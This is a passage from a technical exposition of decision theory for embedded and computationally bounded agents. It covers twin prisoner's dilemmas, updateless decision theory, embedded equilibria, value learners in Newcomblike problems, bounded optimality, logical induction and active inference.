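The best argument for the causal rule is dominance. The agent gets more by defecting whether the twin cooperates (5 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). Unlike refusing to pay for a parked car's protection, which affects whether the car is damaged, defecting has no causal effect on what the twin does. The example of the robot at the fork supports the causal rule more strongly. If the robot conditions on its own action, it avoids the better path because going right would be bad news about its circuits, even though staying on the left does nothing to protect them.

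The twin's move matches the agent's because both result from the same calculation, which the agent is still carrying out, whereas the cosmic ray bypasses the robot's calculation. It therefore seems reasonable to rely on the correlation with the twin and ignore the one with the cosmic ray, but neither simple rule draws this distinction. Demski and Garrabrant discuss the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over its exact copies, and that this control falls off sharply for programs that are only similar. They leave open how to calculate the degree of control.

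### Choosing a policy in advance

A predictor can cause trouble that a twin does not, because it may tell the agent what it has predicted. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, the predictor can't announce an accurate prediction. If the agent sometimes does what it hears, the predictor can steer it by choosing which of several self-fulfilling predictions to announce. But the agent's responses determine which predictions are self-fulfilling, so it can protect itself by choosing a policy that covers every possible announcement, and not just its reply to one.

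Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show that policies matter even when nobody announces anything. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payments reward him for stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

Suppose Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob states a probability of zero and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. But if she is the kind of player who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high.

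| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a low card, hide a high one | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show the card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Before the deal, Alice would want to commit to never showing the card. Once she has seen a low card, keeping that commitment costs her 25 cents, and it would have benefited her only if the card had been high. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, she still keeps the commitment. An updateless agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to, given the probabilities it held then. It also cooperates with an exact copy, because its policy determines both its own move and the copy's.

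The objection to this view is that it requires too much of the earlier self. A Bayesian agent whose prior already contains every possibility can rank all policies in advance, but an embedded agent thinks of new possibilities later. Its earlier self had no opinion about them and may have known too little to decide well. Choosing policies also doesn't supply the missing function. The agent now needs to know what each policy would lead to, including those it is certain not to adopt, so a spurious proof could make a good policy look worthless, just as it did with the $10 bill.

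### Where self-prediction leads

Meulemans and colleagues build their embedded agents on evidential choice because conditioning allows forms of cooperation that interventions rule out, and because current machine-learning models estimate conditional probabilities but don't easily support interventions. Wyeth and Hutter note that joint AIXI, which treats its own actions as evidence, also follows a kind of evidential decision theory.

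The evidence in an action comes from coupled beliefs, in which the agent's own policy carries information about the rest of the world. Two agents may be similar because they have the same origin, as when a company runs many instances of one model, or because they have found similar solutions to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling in a universe that combines a policy π with an environment ν by

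S = log [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))],

where w is the agent's prior. For the neighbouring lawn robots that ran the same unknown program, the right pairing of policy and environment has probability 1/2, while each part alone also has probability 1/2, so S is log 2, or one bit. If the robots' programs were independent, S would be zero. An embedded agent that plans optimally and whose beliefs are entirely uncoupled behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian.

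Suppose the two possible programs now decide whether to cooperate, again with probability 0.9 or 0.1. As with the watering, each robot expects its twin to match its action with probability q = 0.82. It expects 2.46 from cooperating and 1.72 from defecting, so both cooperate.

If the robots play again, they both defect. Having seen two cooperative moves, each is about 99 per cent sure which program they run, so its own next move gives it very little further evidence. Each now thinks its twin will cooperate with probability 0.90 if it cooperates itself and 0.82 if it defects, which gives defecting an expected utility of 4.28 and cooperating 2.70. The coupling came from uncertainty about the program, and it mostly disappeared when the robots became nearly sure which one they run. Their prior has no grain of truth, since neither program describes robots that choose by this calculation.

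Meulemans and colleagues work through a case in which cooperation lasts. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round and doesn't know that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability α to its opponent following the same deterministic policy as itself, and otherwise treats the two policies as independent draws from a broad prior. The payoffs are 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Cooperating is then better exactly when the probability of facing a copy is above one half.

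Every round in which the two agents act alike is evidence that they are copies. Suppose α is 0.2 and the prior for long runs of defection is as follows.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that a policy defects for this long | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability that the opponent is a copy | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.56 |

The agents defect three times, then cooperate from then on. But if policies that always defect against a defector had a prior probability of 0.25 or more, the probability of a copy would never rise above one half, and the agents would defect forever. The outcome depends on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that simplicity favours a high α, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity.

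They call the stable patterns of play embedded equilibria. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one by its own conditional beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. This leaves open what an agent should believe about an action it never takes, which brings back the division by zero. Meulemans and colleagues fill the gap with a limit. Suppose both twins cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Then

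P(twin defects | agent defects) = ε / ε = 1

however small ε becomes. An agent with this belief expects 1 from defecting and 3 from cooperating (in the payoffs of the first table), so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, which holds the other player's move fixed.

The limit depends on which case receives the small probability ε. If ε went instead to the case in which the agent defects and the twin cooperates, the same conditional probability would be 0 / ε = 0, and defecting would be worth 5. The stricter notion of an embedded equilibrium therefore requires all the agents to evaluate actions that nobody takes using one shared distribution, which encodes how their policies depend on each other. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium for some choice of this distribution.

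The main convergence result covers infinitely repeated games in which the players see every past move and know their own payoffs. If the agents have a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, then for every ε > 0 there is a finite time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, they play a subjective embedded equilibrium whose beliefs are within ε of the truth. If they also all share one predictive distribution, their pattern of play comes within ε of one produced by an approximate embedded equilibrium.

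The result is much weaker outside such games. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents have to learn their rewards from experience, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. Like the robot that never opened its valve, an agent might believe that any departure from its present policy would bring disaster. Its predictions can be good for the actions it takes and terrible for those it doesn't, which was also the problem at the fork in the path.

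### What learners settle on

Many learning programs have no model of themselves and keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. Bell and colleagues study what happens to these value-based learners in Newcomblike decision processes, their term for settings where the rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has an open box containing 5 and a closed box containing 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take only the closed box with probability x, the predictor fills that box with probability x. Taking one box earns 10x on average and taking both earns 10x + 5. The average reward of the whole policy is

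x · 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

so the best policy always takes one box and earns 10. But at any fixed x, the learner's records show that taking both boxes earns 5 more. It shifts towards taking both, the predictor fills the closed box less often, and the learner ends up with 5.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it might select is among the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner comes to choose only the actions with the highest estimated value, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges, then it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. In this Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. When the learner's opponent follows the same policy as the learner, that policy is ratifiable only if the pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium, so in the twin dilemma both defect.

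Ratifiable policies are sometimes the best ones. In the Death in Damascus problem, a traveller chooses between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who can predict the traveller's policy, waits in one of them. Surviving gives a reward of 10. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which gives an average reward of 5, and it is also the only ratifiable policy. A learner that always has a single favourite action and explores less and less can't adopt this policy. It keeps changing its favourite city, and because Death can predict the current favourite, its reward falls towards zero.

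Learners that give similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates did better in an uneven version of the problem. The best policy there is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and in simulations these learners reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which such a learner almost surely never settles on any policy, even though a ratifiable policy exists.

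These examples exaggerate how much the world depends on an agent's policy. Most of what a self-driving car encounters responds only to the car's actions, so ordinary value learning should often work well. Where the policy matters more, a learner can assign values to whole policies instead of individual actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners usually converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. Aryal and colleagues had their infra-Bayesian agent compare policies directly, and report that it also behaves optimally in Death in Damascus. As in Newcomb's problem, the agent didn't have to learn how the reward depends on its policy.

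In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) let the environment simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in hypothetical situations. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, and propose using its scores to measure how well it reflects on itself.

The person who hands out the rewards can also affect which decision theory a learner appears to follow. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises the score it receives from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected value of the agent's action. Whether the agent's behaviour matches its own decision theory or the overseer's depends on the situation. Suppose the predictor in the $1 and $10 version of Newcomb's problem is right nine times in ten. An overseer who conditions on the agent's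 choice without looking inside the closed box gives a score of 9 for taking one box and 2 for taking both. Even a causal agent will then take one box, because that choice causes the higher score.

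## What can an agent with limited computation do instead?

Logical omniscience is a problem for an agent that only wants to price a ticket, as it was for the agent that could prove facts about its own program. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1. If the digit is 1, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is 1. The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of a proposition as of anything that implies it, so a coherent agent must be as sure that the digit is 1 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. The same argument applies if the digit is 0. The only coherent prices are therefore $0 and $1, and no known method would let a physical agent find out which is right.

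Most people would pay about 50 cents. But if an agent trades at that price, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can buy or sell and be certain of winning 50 cents, so the agent loses in every logically possible case. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with the point that an agent is safe from such sure losses only if it knows every logical fact that any bookmaker might know.

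Savage pointed out in 1967 that to comply fully with his own theory, someone betting on a remote digit of π has to compute it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. In response, Ian Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* proposed judging people by what they have worked out so far. A set of bets then counts against an agent only if it loses in every case that the agent can't yet rule out. This permits a price of 50 cents for the bet on the digit, but also 3 cents or 97. Bayes' rule can't narrow the range, because calculation gives the agent no new observation to condition on.

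### Choosing a program instead of an act

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) conclude that a theory of rational agents should evaluate programs rather than individual acts, since designers control programs and a program can't output an act before computing it. Having the program first calculate how long to think doesn't help much, because that calculation also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

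Their definition starts from an agent function f, which gives an action for every history of observations. Let V(f, E) be the utility of the history that f produces, averaged over a set E of possible environments by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has the function

f* = arg max V(f, E), over all agent functions f.

A real machine M can run only the programs in some finite set L. At each time step it carries out a limited number of instructions and outputs an action, which may be "do nothing" while the program is still thinking. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

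l* = arg max V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L.

The arg max now returns a program, and the machine acts by running it. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2 to the power of about 67 million possible programs. At least one of these has the best expected results at tournament chess against a given group of grandmasters, and that program is bounded-optimal even if it often misses the best move.

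Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for an automatic mail sorter, which must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 10 seconds, the sorter should run only the slowest. Now suppose instead that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in those 10 seconds, and that the sorter must use the best answer it has when the letter arrives.

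| Program | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| All three, fastest first | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

No other sequence does better than 0.25, so running the most accurate procedure by itself is no longer worthwhile. The sorter does none of this arithmetic. Its designer works with the utility function and the probabilities of the environments, and Russell and Subramanian say explicitly that an agent need not represent the utility function.

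Instead of limiting the machine, a theorist can charge the agent for computing. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, imagine a contestant who must say whether a number is prime. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1. The best program would print the right answer without calculating anything, but the contestant doesn't know which program that is. Halpern and colleagues therefore include "impossible" states, in which a composite number may be prime or a program may stop sooner than it really does. The expected utility of a program M is

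EU(M) = Σ P(s, t) · u(s, t, output, cost), summed over states s and inputs t,

where the output and cost are those of running M on t in state s.

This gives value to information that the usual theory treats as worthless. Suppose a safe contains a secret number, and its combination has 40 binary digits. The agent learns nothing about the secret from the first 20 digits, but knowing them cuts the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million. Taking the effort of computation into account also makes it reasonable to ignore evidence, since an agent will stop reading reports when the next one is worth less than the effort of reading it. Two agents who start with slightly different beliefs and receive the same reports may then stop at opposite conclusions. Halpern and colleagues note that the best automaton with a fixed number of internal states can polarise in this way too.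 It can't follow Bayes' rule exactly once its counter runs out of readings, but there is still a best way to use the readings it has.

Both approaches keep expected utility and apply it to programs. For the designer, each program is a lottery with known odds over environments, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still describes the choice. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) object that this only moves the problem from the agent to the designer. Finding the best program is generally hard, and a designer whose own choice affects the environment may face the same paradoxes as the agent.

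### A market in mathematical sentences

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the probabilities inside the agent but weaken the requirement that they be coherent. They treat the agent's beliefs as prices in a market that runs day by day. Each mathematical sentence has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

1. A theorem prover adds newly proved sentences to a growing list.
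2. Each trader submits a strategy, which gives the number of tickets it would buy or sell at any prices the market might set.
3. The market sets its prices, and the trades go through.
4. Each trader's holdings receive a value in every "world" that is still possible. A world labels each sentence true or false, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with the list of proved sentences.

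A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds still possible on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it.

A trader in this market can profit from tickets that never pay out. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two sentences is true, but can never prove either of them. A trader who buys ten tickets on one at 20 cents each and ten on the other at 30 cents each has spent $5. The tickets are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead without collecting anything. This is possible because the two prices add up to less than $1. A bookmaker's customer, by contrast, can't profit from a ticket that never settles, such as the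 one on "every raven is black".

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) writes the type of a trader as

ℕ → (Prop → [0, 1]) → (Prop → ℚ).

A trader takes the day number and a function from sentences to prices, and returns a function from sentences to quantities. Like an agent of the form (A → O) → A, it takes a function as input.

If no efficient method predicts remote binary digits of π better than chance, a logical inductor's price for "this digit is 1" must eventually approach 50 cents. Suppose the market instead kept the price below 45 cents. A trader could buy one ticket, wait for the theorem prover to settle it, and then buy another. About half the tickets would pay out, so the trader would gain at least 5 cents per ticket on average, and its winnings would grow without limit, which the criterion rules out. Similarly, for decimal digits, the price of "this digit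 is a 7" must approach 10 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the theory, gives the general argument that if prices keep failing to reflect a pattern that an efficient method can identify, some trader can use the pattern to make money.

A logical inductor's market can also price a claim accurately before the theorem prover confirms it. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. The theorem prover can confirm the claim for each input n by running the program, which may take a million days. The logical inductor learns to price the claim about input n close to $1 by day n.

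Its beliefs about itself also become accurate. If a trader bought the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other, no price would balance the trader's orders. Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's strategy to change continuously with the prices, so there is always a price between buying and selling at which the trader does neither. The market then settles so close to 50 cents that no trader can reliably tell which side the price is on. The reflective oracle avoided a similar contradiction by answering at random.

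"Logical Induction" proves that a logical inductor exists by describing a program that runs the whole market. The program lists every efficient trader and makes copies of each with different budgets. The copy of trader k that may lose at most b dollars gets a weight of 2^(−k−b). A "trading firm" combines their weighted orders, adding another trader each day. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some prices leave the firm with no profitable trade. On each day n, the program searches until it finds prices at which the firm's trade gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, so the firm's total gain stays below $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

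Levine suggests that an agent could use such prices to estimate whether another program will cooperate before it has found a proof. But a logical inductor doesn't choose acts or decide which sentences to think about, and Oesterheld and colleagues report that maximising expected utility with its prices fails because of counterfactuals. For example, if a robot never uses its hose, the market refunds every conditional ticket on what would happen if it did, so no trader can profit by correcting a wrong price. The absurd belief that kept the agent from taking the $10 bill could persist in this market too.

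### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld and colleagues address this by judging an agent only on the rewards it actually receives. In each round, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one and estimates its reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Like the agent, a hypothesis takes the set of options and outputs a choice and an estimate of its reward. It doesn't have to describe the world, so it can leave out as much as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis does.

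A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if some hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The record of those tests,

Σ (reward − promise), summed over the test rounds,

must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis. One test can lower the record by at most 1, so an agent can't reject a hypothesis forever without testing it infinitely often.

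For example, suppose that in each round the agent chooses between a certain reward of x and a ticket that pays the value of a remote binary digit of π. The value of x alternates between 0.6 and 0.3. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises exactly x. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, this hypothesis earns about 0.5 per test, so its record rises. The agent's estimate must therefore eventually be at least 0.49 too, and the same argument applies to every promise below 0.5.

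In the long run, the agent must estimate at least 0.6 in half the rounds and about 0.5 in the others. Since it must not overestimate, it has to earn an average of 0.55. Always taking the certain reward would earn 0.45, and always taking the digit 0.5. To reach 0.55, the agent must take the certain reward when x is 0.6 and the digit when x is 0.3, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. This argument uses no hypothesis that assigns a probability to the digit.

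The same conditions solve a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. Taking the $10 gives a reward of 1, and taking the $5 gives 0.5. The agent gets the predicted reward every time it tests the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1", so it can't reject that hypothesis forever, whatever it might prove about a bill it doesn't take.

Some problems are set up so that whichever option the agent chooses, the other is worth more. In one that Oesterheld and colleagues use, option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this problem, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent that always takes the better option can't exist here. But a boundedly rational inductive agent can learn from the rewards it gets. Taking B always yields 0, and the hypothesis "take A and expect 0.5" is always correct about the reward, so the agent learns to take A in nearly every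 round.

This behaviour counts as a failure under theories that measure regret. After 100 rounds of taking A, the agent has 50 points, and it appears that it could have had 100 by taking B. No deterministic agent could have collected those 100 points, because switching to B would have changed what B paid. The coherence arguments require bets that affect the agent only through their payoffs. Here the payoff can depend on the agent's choice in any way, because each hypothesis covers only the option it recommends, and the agent can test it by taking that option.

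In Newcomb's problem, these agents learn to take one box. Two of them playing the prisoner's dilemma can learn to cooperate, but the theory doesn't predict that they will. Their play can come arbitrarily close to any pattern that gives each player more than it could guarantee with a fixed move.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for the right to choose, and none can bid more than its current wealth. The highest bidder pays the amount it promised, the agent follows its recommendation, and the bidder receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 for the digit ticket loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, and soon can't afford that bid. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, so that none goes untested forever. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, so it can't be one of them.

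The criterion covers only the reward in the current round and assumes that a test will not ruin later rounds. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a large reward for opening the valve that floods the robot's motor, the criterion requires the agent to open it.

### The nearest belief within reach

Variational updating is a more practical response to limited computation, and machine-learning researchers use it widely. The agent keeps Bayes' rule as its standard but restricts its beliefs to a family of distributions that are easy to store and calculate with. After an observation o, it chooses the distribution q in the family that minimises the free energy,

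F(q) = Σ q(s) · ln [q(s) / P(o, s)] = D(q, posterior) − ln P(o), with the sum over hidden states s.

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when q equals the true posterior and positive otherwise. P(o) doesn't depend on q, so the q with the lowest free energy also has the smallest divergence from the posterior. The agent can find this q without calculating P(o), the divisor in Bayes' rule, which would require a sum over every hypothesis. If the family includes the posterior, this q equals the posterior.

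Suppose a gardener's rain gauge gains one unit of water if it rains and one if the sprinkler runs. The two causes are independent, and each has a probability of one half. If the gauge reads one, Bayes' rule gives "rain only" and "sprinkler only" a probability of one half each. Now suppose the gardener's beliefs must always treat the causes as independent, which with 20 causes would reduce the numbers to store from about a million to 20. Any belief of this kind that is uncertain about both causes gives some probability to "both" and "neither". The reading has ruled these out, so the belief's divergence from the posterior is infinite. The nearest permitted beliefs are certainty in "rain only" and certainty in "sprinkler only".

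The gardener's new belief obeys the laws of probability but is far too confident. A bookmaker who knew that the gardener would settle on rain could also use a Lewis–Teller book. The planned price is $1, the conditional price is 50 cents, and the reading has probability one half, so the gardener is sure to lose 25 cents on a $1 ticket.

Karl Friston and his colleagues extend variational updating to action in a theory called active inference. The agent's goals take the form of a probability distribution C over observations, with high probability for those it prefers. In a standard version, the agent picks the policy π with the lowest expected free energy,

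G(π) = −Σ Q(o | π) · ln C(o) − I(π), summed over observations o.

Q(o | π) is the probability the agent assigns to observation o if it follows π, and I(π) is the information it expects to gain about hidden states. If we define U(o) as ln C(o), the first term is minus the expected utility. The agent therefore maximises expected utility plus expected information gain. When all policies have the same expected information gain, it ranks them exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. Conversely, any utility function over a finite set of observations yields a distribution C proportional to e^U. But doubling every utility doubles the weight of utility relative to information gain for this agent, while it leaves an expected utility maximiser's choices unchanged.

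The information term gives an active-inference agent a reason to read the barometer even if it can do nothing with the result. The reading carries about 0.16 nats of information about rain, which the agent counts as a gain. An expected utility maximiser would pay nothing for the reading if no rain ticket were for sale.

The term can also make the agent prefer uncertainty. Suppose C assigns 0.8 to "wet" and 0.2 to "dry", and the sensor reveals the lawn's true state. A policy that is certain to wet the lawn has an expected utility of ln 0.8, or −0.22, and provides no information, so G is 0.22. A policy that wets it with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of −0.50, but the sensor resolves 0.50 nats of uncertainty, so G is zero and the agent prefers this policy. As with the mother who would rather toss a coin for the treat, no utility function over the two outcomes alone could represent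 this preference. Since C is defined over observations, an agent that can wet the sensor directly has the same reason to do it as any robot whose utility depends on its sensor readings.

### Guarantees in the limit and the decision at hand

| | Representation | Interface | Embedding | Where bets remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | Whatever the best program contains | Observations in, an action or a pause out at each step | A program on a specified machine | The designer's choice among lotteries over environments |
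| Logical induction | A price for each sentence | Proved sentences in, prices out | A computable program with no fixed speed limit | Trades in tickets on sentences |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Hypotheses with promises and records | Options and rewards in, a choice and an estimate out | A program slightly slower than its hypotheses | Bids for control of the next choice |
| Active inference | A restricted distribution, a world-model and preferred observations | Observations in, actions out | Physical states that encode the distribution | A Lewis–Teller book against predictable errors |

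Suppose an agent must choose once between a payoff equal to the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π and a certain payoff of 0.6. The two theories with guarantees about learning don't determine which it should choose. We could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with any others, and it would still be a logical inductor. A boundedly rational inductive agent could likewise choose wrongly in its first million rounds and still qualify as one. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence and every margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of $1. Such a program could be used to determine which sentences are provable, which no program can do.

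Oesterheld and colleagues accept that their agent need not bet correctly "out-of-the-box". They argue that no theory could specify the best use of, say, ten hours of computing for every problem, so a theory of bounded rationality can only require the agent to learn.

The constructions do imply some bounds at finite times, but they are discouragingly large. For the logical inductor, the weights in the trading firm imply that trader k with a budget of b dollars can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the twentieth trader with a budget of $10, that is about $3.2 billion in a market for $1 tickets. The bound limits how much the trader can gain in total from the market's mistakes, but it doesn't show when the mistakes will stop.

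In the auction, the allowances determine how long the agent may take to learn, and a designer can shorten the wait for a good hypothesis only by also giving bad ones more to spend. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. The agent's average overestimate after 1,000 rounds is then at most about 0.012, but the tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save enough to promise 0.5. With an allowance of 1/(√n · i²), it would need only about 660 rounds, but the average overestimate after 1,000 rounds could be as high as 0.10.

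The objection that such guarantees establish little about any single decision is therefore right, and it is most serious for an agent that faces a problem unlike any it has met. It is less serious for an agent facing the distant digit, which can practise on nearer digits and check the answers. Bounded optimality does apply to a single decision on a finite machine, but someone has to supply the probabilities of the environments and find the best program. Variational updating gives the agent an answer in time to act, but with no general limit on how far that answer is from the true posterior, because calculating the distance from the free energy also requires P(o).
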